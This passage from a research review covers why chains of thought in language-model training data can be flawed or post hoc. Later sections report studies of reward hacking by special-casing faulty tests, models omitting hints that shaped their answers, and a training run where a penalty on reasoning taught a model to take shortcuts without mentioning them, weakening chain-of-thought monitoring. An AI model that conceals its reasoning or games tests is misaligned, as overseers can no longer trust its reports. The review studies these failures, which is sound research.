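| Source | Problems | Model | Judge | Flawed share of right-answer solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | GSM8K | 70B, trained on human solutions | People | 11.4% |
| Uesato and colleagues | GSM8K | 70B, trained on its own solutions | People | 19.8% |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | StrategyQA | Llama-2 7B | GPT-4 | 81% |
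| Ding and colleagues | DAPO-Math | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |

The two versions of the 70B model gave wrong answers at similar rates (22.3% and 23.5%), so a test of answers alone would have missed the difference in their reasoning. That difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. For the model trained on its own solutions, the reasoning error rate is 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

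Automatic judges have a similar problem. Ding and colleagues found that many existing graders caught most flawed solutions but also rejected sound ones, often for minor faults such as an unsimplified fraction. Qwen3-32B is a stronger judge, but some of the 20–40% of solutions it rejected may also be sound.

They also found that flawed solutions were most common on problems the model seldom solved, as the formula predicts. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning on final answers, it solved more problems, but the share of its right-answer solutions that were flawed stayed at about 30%.

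### How flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with rewards for final answers alone. They then categorised the flaws in solutions where the model reached the right answer, using problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Four people reviewed the cases.

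| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and concludes that a rule always holds | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Writes $x = 1003$ after confused working that doesn't lead there | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
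| Irrelevant error | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

The pencil solution that adds 2 and 2 gets the right answer by coincidence. A student that copies the unchecked division learns a mostly correct method with a gap in it, while one that copies the cancelled 6s learns a false rule, and a single error rate doesn't distinguish these flaws.

In one solution with a miracle step, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs, found that both failed, and then tried the correct pair without explaining why. It checked the case $n = 1$ and declared the pair a solution for every $n$.

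To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues asked the model for its answer with no reasoning and searched for the most probable answers, collecting 64 candidates per problem. These included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time. The candidates included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many of these answers in pretraining.

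Memorisation is plausible, but the evidence also fits rough estimation. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810. The classification covered only 21 miracle steps, so the gap between 83% and 63% probably reflects a handful of problems.

In the same experiments, the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one right answer kept rising as the model made more attempts. The share with at least one attempt that had both a right answer and sound reasoning was much lower and levelled off at around 64 attempts. When developers draw hundreds or thousands of samples for hard problems, some of the extra problems the model appears to solve may therefore be false positives.

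Stronger models from 2025 also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested four of them on 32 questions and found flawed reasoning in between 4 of 29 correctly answered solutions (GPT-5) and 12 of 25 (o4-mini). They chose these questions because the small model's right answers to them all came from flawed reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

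### Whether seeing the answer makes it worse

One would expect rationalisation to produce more false positives than sampling, but little evidence has been published. Singh and colleagues saw a substantial increase in false positives in preliminary experiments. They mention it in a single sentence and give no rates, so the increase could have been from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 60%.

*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) compared hinted rationales step by step with reference reasoning on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The rationales frequently failed to match the reference, even on questions the model could answer without the hint. The usual faults were missing key facts, flawed reasoning, or irrelevant steps. Supplying the supporting evidence along with the answer helped a lot on HotpotQA but less, and less consistently,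 on MuSiQue.

Hinted rationales rarely match the reference, which undermines the idea that a model can explain any answer it can find. The hints may not be the cause, because unhinted rationales might match just as rarely. A rationale can also be sound even if it follows different steps from the reference.

In a pilot study for *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and o4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) with and without the answer on two benchmarks. On PRMBench, where the task is to find faulty steps in a given solution, seeing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and a tiny one in the twelfth. The other benchmark, ROSCOE, scores rationales that the models write themselves. Seeing the answer improved all four models' scores on one of its four datasets, CosmosQA,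 but brought no consistent gain on the other three.

The pilot is evidence against the idea that knowing the answer will repair a model's reasoning. It is weaker evidence about false positives in training data, because PRMBench tests how well models judge reasoning steps, not how well they write them, and ROSCOE's automatic scores largely measure how well the steps match the source text, so a fluent but invalid rationale can still score well.

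In *Co-PatcheR*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained 14-billion-parameter models to fix software bugs, using reasoning from larger models. In one experiment, they showed the larger model the correct fix and told it to write reasoning that didn't mention the fix. When the prompt contained too little of the surrounding code, the larger model made up details, such as a function that the code probably contained. The smaller model trained on this reasoning did the same. Tang's group examined ten bugs that the smaller model could fix before this training but not after, and traced six of the failures to invented names.

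Accuracy after training doesn't settle the comparison either. With Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, Lee and colleagues got 78.5% from rejection sampling and 76.2% from STaR with hints, but their rejection sampling drew 16 samples per question, far more than standard STaR. Li and Zhang used the instruction-tuned version and found the reverse, with 71.5% for rejection sampling and 73.0% for STaR. The missing evidence is a count of flawed rationales from the same model on the same questions, with and without the hint, by a judge that can't tell which rationales were written with it.

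### What flawed rationales do to the trained model

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding more solutions with correct answers to the same problems. They kept the problem set fixed at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of solutions from 10,000 to 128,000, all written by a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Math-7B. Accuracy on MATH eventually stopped improving, and accuracy on GSM8K eventually fell.

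They blame flawed steps that the answer check lets through. When a solution contains a bad step and then recovers, fine-tuning raises the probability of the good step given the bad one. The model learns an association that works on that training problem but can cause mistakes on a new one. Training on more solutions adds more of these associations.

To test this, Setlur and colleagues found steps after which the model usually reached a wrong answer, and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly. Every example would have passed the answer check, but the model trained on them did worse than the model that had written the original solutions. The inserted steps were chosen to mislead and were probably much more frequent than natural ones, so the experiment shows that flawed steps can do harm, but not how much harm they do at a natural rate of 20–40%.

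Ding and colleagues found that the effect of rewarding solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning changes during reinforcement learning. When they penalised these solutions as much as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up clearly better on AIME 2024. They argue that a weak model has few sound solutions to learn from, so even a flawed one helps it improve, but that rewarding flawed solutions holds the model back once it can write sound ones.

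Their method, FAPO, builds this into the reward. A sound solution gets 1, a flawed one with the right answer gets 0, and a wrong one gets −1. GRPO then compares each reward with the average for the question. In the pencil example, with five solutions that multiply, one that adds and two with the wrong answer, ordinary GRPO gives the adding solution a weight of 0.58, the same as the multiplying ones. Under FAPO its weight is −0.44, so training makes it less likely. If a weaker model had produced one solution of each kind and six wrong answers, the adding solution would get a weight of 0.90 and training would make it more likely. The weight becomes negative once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

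Models trained with FAPO scored higher than models trained the same way without the penalty on two years of AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at nearly every point in training. Rejection sampling has no negative weights, but the finding suggests that developers who run several rounds could keep flawed solutions in the first round and filter more strictly later, though none of these experiments tested this.

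### Whether to filter by answer at all

A rationale with a wrong answer might still be useful for training. Tang's group reports that the developers of Sky-T1 and s1, two reasoning models trained cheaply on other models' solutions, held that mathematics solutions with wrong answers still teach a model how to structure its reasoning.

Tang's group found otherwise for software repair, where training on filtered rather than unfiltered data improved locating the fault, writing the fix and testing it. For locating faults, they kept the two training sets the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. They suggest that a small model's pretraining includes plenty of mathematics, so it needs to learn only the form of long reasoning, but little software repair, so there it has to learn the content as well. Earlier results fit this explanation, since wrong-answer rationales helped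 in *Shape of Thought* and unfiltered agent trajectories hurt performance in *daVinci-Agency*. But nobody has tested it directly, for instance by varying how familiar a subject is to one model.

The OpenThoughts project ran the largest set of experiments on filtering. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 solutions, applied one filter at a time, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the remaining solutions. These are some of the results for training on mathematics problems, given as average percentage scores on three mathematics tests.

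| Filter | Solutions used | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 64.8 |
| Shortest solutions | 31,600 | 63.7 |
| Solutions that a GPT model judged correct | 31,600 | 61.4 |

Filtering solutions for correctness led to a lower score than discarding half of them at random. For code and science, some filters did better than random discarding, but none clearly beat training on everything. The project therefore did not filter answers for its final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

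A likely reason is that filtering for correctness removes hard problems more often than easy ones, and hard problems are valuable. In another experiment, Guha and colleagues found that selecting difficult questions, or questions with long responses, improved results by 4 to 6 points over random selection. DeepSeek-R1 is also a strong teacher, so there may have been few bad solutions to remove. The result applies to long solutions from a strong model, so it doesn't justify skipping the check when a weak model trains on its own attempts. It also concerns filtering out wrong answers, not wrong reasoning behind right answers.

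### Grading the steps

The obvious remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer. Uesato and colleagues reduced the share of right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning to 3.4%, compared with 14.0% in earlier work that only prompted PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. The 3.4% came from a reward model trained only on final answers, though reports often credit human marking of steps. After each step, the model predicted whether the solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human marks for the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect the model learned to recognise correct steps because that is easier than working out the final answer. A reward model trained on human marks did about as well, at 3.8%.

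Li and Zhang added a step grader to rejection sampling fine-tuning and to ReST-EM, and average accuracy over four datasets rose by 1.9 to 3.6 points. They trained the grader without human labels, using an earlier method that counts a step as good if random continuations from it reach the right answer. This reintroduces the problem of lucky guesses, because on a yes/no question about half of the continuations from a worthless step will end correctly.

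The K-STaR method needs no grader. The model lists the pieces of knowledge that a question requires and notes which one it uses at each step. Software then ranks the rationales that reach the right answer by how often their pieces of knowledge, and the order of those pieces, occur in the others. K-STaR scored at least 2.5 points higher than every version with a grader. But if most of the rationales share a flaw, the ranking will favour rationales with that flaw.

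Graders that reject too many sound solutions are a particular problem for hard questions. Suppose that 30 of 100 right-answer solutions are flawed, and a grader catches 27 of them but also rejects 21 of the 70 sound ones. That leaves 49 sound solutions and 3 flawed ones, so the flawed share falls from 30% to about 6%. But a hard question may have only one sound sampled solution, and this grader has a 30% chance of rejecting it.

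Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to locate errors more exactly. It lost points for placing an error far from the step where it occurred, so it scored lower for guessing that a solution was flawed than for finding the flaw. The training labels came from Qwen3-32B, whose mistakes the grader will tend to repeat. Mang and colleagues used a separate marking scheme for each problem and rewarded solutions by how well they met it. This cut miracle steps by 71%. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The drawback is that every training problem needs its own scheme.

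Kawabata and Sugawara compared rationales instead of marking them. They ran knockout tournaments in which the model that had written the rationales judged each pair several times, in both orders, to pick the better one. They used the winners to train a verifier, a model that chooses among finished solutions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the verifier picked the one valid solution out of five 53.1% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a verifier trained on right-answer solutions that had not been selected this way. But the more rounds a rationale has to win, the more the judge's biases affect the selection, and this judge tended to pick longer text.

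### Asking follow-up questions

Lee and colleagues used their follow-up questions to filter rationales. They discarded any rationale that led the model to too many wrong verdicts on the individual options, and fine-tuned on the rest. With Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy on ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate admission tests, from 64.4% with ordinary rejection sampling to 66.1%. The gains on two other sets were less than a point. Also using the follow-up results for preference training raised ReClor accuracy to 69.5%. Training on the answers alone reached 77.4%, so on these questions the method improves reasoning more clearly than accuracy.

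The filter tests whether a rationale points consistently to one option, and an unsound rationale can do that. A rationale that says "the answer is the grocery cart, because that is the right place for grapes" would probably pass every follow-up question. Hinted rationales often have this form, so the filter may be least effective on them, even though they most need filtering. Lee and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions, and other kinds of question would need different follow-ups.

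### Learning from failed attempts

Failed solutions can show which steps in the successful ones matter. Setlur and colleagues score a step by the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. For example, a problem might ask for the price of an apple when 4 apples and 3 pears cost $25, and 7 apples and 6 pears cost $49. Adding the two equations gives 11 apples and 9 pears for $74, which is true but doesn't help, and the model often goes wrong afterwards. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second immediately gives the price of an apple, $1. If solutions containing either step end in $1, checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish the useful step from the unhelpful one.

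The researchers mostly used a version that cut each failed solution off at the first step from which the model could no longer be expected to recover. They then trained the model to prefer a correct solution over this fragment. This helped as much as having eight times as much ordinary training data, while rejection sampling helped as much as doubling the data. The choice of fragment was essential, because pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones gave no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

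The scores depend on the model that continues the solutions. If it has memorised its training problems, it will reach the right answer even from a bad step, so the bad step will score well. In a small path-finding task, the method worked when Setlur and colleagues started from a lightly trained model and failed when they started from an over-trained one. Continuing from each step many times also takes far more computation than checking one answer.

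### Checking proofs by machine

A proof checker such as Lean is the strictest check, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It would reject the cancelled 6s and the division by a possible zero. A correct answer that was guessed or remembered would also fail without a valid derivation.

Formal proof checking works only for problems that someone has stated in the checker's formal language, which rules out most everyday questions and much of science. A mistranslation can also make the formal statement easier than the original problem, in which case the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The checker verifies only the formal proof, not the prose around it. A model learning to reason in ordinary language trains on that prose, which may explain the proof badly or describe a route to it that the model never took.

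## Post-hoc rationales: when the written steps did not produce the answer

A model can write a correct derivation that it didn't use to find the answer. It may have memorised the answer, guessed it or copied it from the prompt, and then written steps that lead to it. Grading the steps won't reveal this, because they may all be correct.

### Four properties of a rationale

A rationale is sound if its steps are true and support the answer, and persuasive if readers find it convincing. It is post hoc if the model had already settled on the answer before writing the rationale, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A reader can judge soundness from the question and the text alone, but whether a rationale is post hoc or faithful depends on how the model arrived at its answer, which the text may not show.

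*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". One of its prompts warns the model against writing something that wasn't part of its reasoning and against leaving out something that mattered to the answer. A rationale that never mentions a hint that influenced the answer is unfaithful by omission, even if everything in it is true.

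| Rationale | Sound | Post hoc | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct proof, written for a theorem the writer already knew to be true | Yes | Yes | Not as an account of why the writer believes the theorem |
| "There are 2 boxes and 2 pencils, and 2 + 2 = 4", from a model that did add them | No | No | Yes |
| "The boxes have pencils in them, which makes four in all", from a model that found 4 in its prompt | No | Yes | No |
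| "The prompt gives 4 as the answer, and 2 × 2 = 4 confirms it", from the same model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rationale that adds the number of boxes to the number of pencils accurately describes the model's faulty reasoning, so it helps predict how the model will handle three boxes of four pencils.

Post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning are also poor measures of each other. A common assumption is that reasoning is probably post hoc if the model gives the same answer with and without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the answer stayed the same mostly when the model began with a strong belief about it, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely when that belief was weak.

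Zelikman and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank rationales by how well they justified an answer that the workers were told to treat as correct. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationales above those of the untrained model. These rankings measure how persuasive the rationales were, so they don't show how either model chose its answers.

### Rationales that support a different answer

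In one CommonsenseQA question, Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the task is to pick where he might have been. A STaR model that had learned to copy hints generated a rationale that people can wait for flights at an airport, then gave "train station" as the answer. The dataset lists "train station" as correct, so the output would pass the answer check.

This rationale is neither sound nor persuasive. It is also unfaithful if the hint produced the answer, because it doesn't mention the hint. It is less clear whether the rationale is post hoc. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes post-hoc reasoning, which a model builds backwards from a predetermined answer to justify it, from spurious reasoning chains, whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. The airport rationale fits the second description better, since it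 argues for another option.

Models trained without hints, such as the one in the crowdworkers' test, do this too. When asked what happens in a museum with narrow halls, that model wrote that the answer must be something that would give people sore feet and that people who feel cramped want to go elsewhere, then chose "crowding". When asked about the result of instituting civil action, it wrote that people who go to court are likely to have hurt feelings, then chose "going to court". "Sore feet" and "hurt feelings" were among the other options. Both final answers were correct, but the model probably didn't get them from the arguments it wrote. Newer models seldom write anything so clumsy, but a more fluent model's arguments could be just as disconnected from its answers, and the disconnection would be harder to notice.

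### How an early answer passes the check

Rejection sampling keeps the answer out of the prompt, but it can't stop a model from settling on one early. Suppose that the model settles on an answer $a$ with probability $p(a \mid x)$ before it writes anything, then writes a rationale that leads to $a$. Its rationales have the distribution

$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\, p(r \mid x, a)$$

The answer check keeps only samples where $a = y$, so the remaining rationales have the distribution $p(r \mid x, a = y)$. This has the same form as $q(r \mid x, \text{hint } y)$, which rationalisation samples from. In effect, the model supplies its own hint, and the check removes the attempts where that hint was wrong.

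Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, attribute post-hoc rationales to training that rewards a correct answer whether or not it depends on the written steps. Prompts can also encourage these rationales. The default instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* tell the model to make sure its reasoning supports its final choice, and a model can comply by choosing an answer first and then writing reasoning to support it.

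Early answers are most likely on questions that a model can answer without reasoning, such as multiple-choice questions and problems it has memorised. They can account for few of the right answers on tasks that the model can't do without writing out steps. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to select three such tasks for their experiments. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
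|---|---|---|
| Fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate | 18 | 100 |
| Calculations with dates and business days | 15 | 93 |
| Area of the largest island in a grid | 18 | 92.5 |

On these tasks, most of the right answers needed the written reasoning in some form, but the model may not have used it in the way the words suggest. Each extra token also gives a model more internal computation, and researchers have trained models to keep their accuracy while writing meaningless dots in place of reasoning.

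### Testing whether the steps matter

In an influential 2023 test, Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted a bias in the prompt to see whether models would mention its influence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes one version, in which the team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often produced plausible explanations for answers that the bias had determined.

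Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short, reworded it, inserted a mistake or replaced it with filler, and then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same whichever edit is made, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The edits changed the answer in some cases but not others, and the tests covered only a few multiple-choice datasets.

Tests that insert a mistake into the written reasoning can also count good behaviour as unfaithful. A model may detect the mistake, ignore it and give the correct answer, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls perhaps the preferred behaviour. The paper therefore tests whether a direction in the model's internal activations encodes the answer before the written reasoning begins, and whether that direction helps to cause the answer.

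Reasoning models also often fail to mention hints that influence their answers. In experiments summarised in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, researchers added an explicit answer to the prompt. The models usually chose that answer and justified it, though they would often have picked a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the figures cover only prompts with a planted answer, so they don't measure how often a model misreports its reasoning on ordinary questions.

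The same review describes models that make a mistake in a written step and correct it without writing down the correction. Anyone who followed the steps literally would get a different answer. Such a rationale is incomplete, but it isn't necessarily post hoc, since most of its steps may have contributed to the answer.

### Whether rationalised data makes a model unfaithful

One might expect a model trained on hinted rationales to become less faithful itself. The argument has four premises:

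1. A model that can see the answer writes a rationale that depends on it.
2. Fine-tuning with the hint deleted teaches the trained model to write the same kind of text.
3. To write such text without a hint, the trained model settles on an answer first and argues towards it.
4. The rationale then presents itself as the source of the answer, which it isn't.

The first premise is well supported, including by Peng and colleagues, who measure how strongly a visible answer anchors the text. The second follows from the fine-tuning loss. If the third is true, the fourth usually is too, because few examples in the training text mention that the answer came first.

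The third premise is uncertain, and probably depends on what the rationales contain. Take the training example "The boxes have pencils in them, which makes four in all." The text before "four" doesn't calculate it, so the model can predict the word only by working out or guessing the number from the question. Many such examples would train it to do what the premise describes. In "There are 2 boxes with 2 pencils in each, and 2 × 2 = 4", however, the model can get the last number from the expression before it, even if the writer of the example had the answer in its prompt. Hinted rationales that show the calculation should therefore do less damage than those that only state the answer.

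STaR provides weak evidence against the strongest form of the premise. Trained with hints, it scored 12.5 points higher on CommonsenseQA than GPT-J trained on answers alone, so training on rationales did more than teach the model to guess an answer and then justify it. The evidence is weak because only about a tenth of STaR's final training examples were generated with hints.

### A model trained to reason post hoc

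Liu and colleagues trained a model to reason post hoc so that they had a known case on which to test their measures. They started from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples for each of the three tasks above. They trained a control model on questions, rationales and answers in the usual way. They trained the post-hoc model on the same rationales and answers, but its prompts also gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it.

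Their measure of post-hoc reasoning, called Necessity, compares the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, $p_\text{orig}$, with the probability of the same answer when the prompt forbids reasoning, $p_\text{nec}$:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p_\text{orig} - \log p_\text{nec}}{-(\log p_\text{orig} + \log p_\text{nec})}$$

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with reasoning and 0.1 without, Necessity is 0.91. If both probabilities are 0.9, Necessity is 0 because the reasoning made no difference. The measure can be misleadingly high when the model is almost certain of the answer with or without reasoning. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 give a Necessity of 0.82, although the model would nearly always give the same answer without reasoning.

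Necessity kept falling during training on all three tasks, as the researchers had predicted. They designed two other measures to detect encoded reasoning and reasoning that happens outside the text. These measures replace the written reasoning with a paraphrase or with reasoning about an unrelated task. The researchers did not predict how the post-hoc model would score on them.

This is good evidence that Necessity can detect post-hoc reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about rationalisation, because the experiment reverses the usual arrangement:

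| | Writer of the rationales saw the answer | Answer in the training prompt | Answer in the prompt during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | Yes | No | No |
| Post-hoc model | No | Yes | Yes |

When the researchers measured Necessity, the post-hoc model still had the answer in its prompt, even when they told it not to reason. It could copy that answer, so we would expect low Necessity. A model trained on rationalised data, however, has no answer to copy on a new question.

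To test the third premise, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with hinted rationales and one with unhinted rationales, with no hint in either set of prompts. They could then compare the two copies' Necessity on new questions. Liu and colleagues did not run this comparison. They also caution that removing the reasoning may give some models an unfamiliar kind of input, which could raise the score for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

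### A tendency that outlasted its prompt

An experiment on cheating comes closer to rationalisation, because the researchers deleted part of the prompt before training. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to special-case the faulty one, which the researchers call a hack. They generated solutions with an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time.

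They then drew ten solutions per problem, selected those without hacks, and used a language model and manual inspection to remove any hacked solutions the selection had missed. This left 146 solutions. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these with the original instruction in the prompt, and its hack rate fell. They trained another copy on the same solutions with the instruction deleted, and it hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training.

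The cause is probably in the reasoning. Half of the rationales mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers, and a faulty test expected 10 when the largest was 30. The rationale described a program that would return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but the program that followed correctly returned the largest. A filter on outcomes keeps this solution, so the model is trained on a rationale that contains a plan to cheat.

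The same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already hacked often, and training on the data made them hack less. But every model hacked more after this training than after training with the instruction kept. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that much of the effect comes from the text itself. Some traits pass only between copies of the same model, through patterns with no visible meaning, but that kind of transfer alone couldn't explain these results in other models.

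Rationalisation also deletes part of the prompt and filters by the final answer, so a tendency could survive in the same way. It would be a different tendency, because a hint supplies a fact, while the instruction in this experiment encouraged a kind of behaviour. A model that had learned to argue towards a given answer would have to supply its own when none was given. The experiment didn't test whether that happens, and it covered only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers also didn't train a model on the programs alone, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the reasoning. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

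### Reading a model's reasoning to oversee it

Developers increasingly use people or other models to read a model's reasoning and look for signs of cheating or deception. Liu and colleagues cite research at OpenAI in which this monitoring worked far better than watching the model's actions alone. It works only if the written reasoning includes what led to the action, because a post-hoc rationale for a harmful choice can read just like an honest rationale for a harmless one.

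Liu and colleagues also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and other researchers, who caution that written reasoning may be a reliable record only on tasks that the model can't do without it. A complicated attack may need many written steps, but deciding to special-case one test takes very few, so a model could do it without writing anything down.

Training can also remove the evidence. Google analysed an example in October 2026, alongside the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

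- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts increased by 26% over the run.
- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the text probably caused the change.

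### Filtering rationales by their wording

Developers often filter rationales by wording, and an obvious filter for hinted data is to discard any rationale that mentions the hint. If 70 of 100 hinted rationales depend on the hint and 40 of those mention it, the filter leaves 60 rationales, 30 of which depend on the hint without mentioning it. The share that depends on the hint falls from 70% to 50%, but the share of hint-dependent rationales that mention it falls from 57% to zero. The resulting training data contains many conclusions drawn from a hint and no example of acknowledging one. Tang's group had a similar aim when they told the larger model not to mention the correct software fix.

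Google's result doesn't show that every such filter teaches concealment. In that run, the penalty changed the model writing the reasoning, which could gradually find wordings that avoided the penalty. A filter applied once to finished text can't change the model that wrote it. The risk grows if developers repeat the process, because each new model has trained on text that passed the last filter. Rejection sampling is a special case of reinforcement learning, so several rounds of filtering by wording put pressure on the text much as a penalty does.

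The risk also depends on what the filter removes. DeepSeek's team removed rationales that mixed languages, and nothing in Google's result suggests that this would hide a model's intentions. Filtering out phrases like "the answer must be 4, so" is riskier, because it removes evidence that the answer came first.

### Putting the justification after the answer

Developers could instead leave the order visible by telling the model to state its final answer immediately and then justify it. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) tested this instruction in *Post-Reasoning* as a way to improve models that answer without reasoning. It adds almost no computation for users who want only the answer, because they can stop the model before it writes the justification.

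Telling models to answer first and then justify the answer gave higher accuracy than direct answering in 84.62% of the 117 combinations of 13 models and nine benchmarks. The justification comes after the answer and can't affect it, so the gain must come from the instruction. Sin and colleagues suggest that being told to justify an answer changes how the model produces it.

The average relative improvement of 15.57% overstates the gains, and some scores fell. Llama-3.1-8B doubled its score on one set of competition problems, but only from 1.44% to 2.88%. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 19.78% to 28.73% on AMC 8, a school mathematics competition, and from 34.27% to 35.78% on GSM8K.

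Sin and colleagues also fine-tuned ten models on their own justifications. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a justification $r$, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, y)$$

As in rationalisation, the model writes its reasoning after seeing the answer. But here the answer stays in the text during both training and inference, so there is no hint to delete and no mismatch between the two. The training loss excludes the answer, yet the tuned models answered more accurately than with the instruction alone in 73.33% of cases. The paper also cites earlier work on vision tasks in which models fine-tuned to answer first did worse than models fine-tuned without any reasoning.

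When the answer comes first, readers can see that the steps after it are a justification, but the justification can still be unfaithful. A model that guessed may give a plausible reason for its guess. The larger drawback is that the model can't use written steps to find the answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.69% on GSM8K when it answered first and justified afterwards, whereas a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Carrino and colleagues trained with GRPO to reason before answering reached 71.0%.

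## Learning to reason without the answer from text written with it

Rationalisation removes the answer from the prompt before training, so the student has to imitate a writer that had more information. The writer picked each token from $p(r_t \mid x, y, r_{<t})$, where $r_{<t}$ is the rationale so far, but the student has to pick from $p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$, without the answer $y$. This train–inference mismatch can do harm even if every step of the rationale is correct.

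Suppose a problem asks for two whole numbers with a sum of 17 and a product of 60. A model without the answer might list the pairs that multiply to 60 (1 and 60, 2 and 30, 3 and 20, 4 and 15, 5 and 12) and add up each pair until one gives 17. A model with the answer in its prompt can write "Try 5 and 12: 5 + 12 = 17 and 5 × 12 = 60." Both rationales are sound, but nothing in the question explains why the second starts with 5 and 12. A student trained on rationales like the second learns to name a pair and confirm it. Given a sum of 19 and a product of 84, it might try 6 and 13, get 78, and have no example of what to do next, because its training data included no failed attempts.

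Rejection sampling also favours lucky first guesses, since it keeps only solutions that reach the correct answer. But the model made those guesses from the question alone, so the student could make them too.

### How a visible solution changes the writing

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much a model's text changes when it gets help. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and picked 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. The model then solved them again with different amounts of help in the prompt. They counted uses of ten words that usually signal doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

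| Added to the question | Right answers | Average length (tokens) | Hedging words per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution's final write-up, without its long reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
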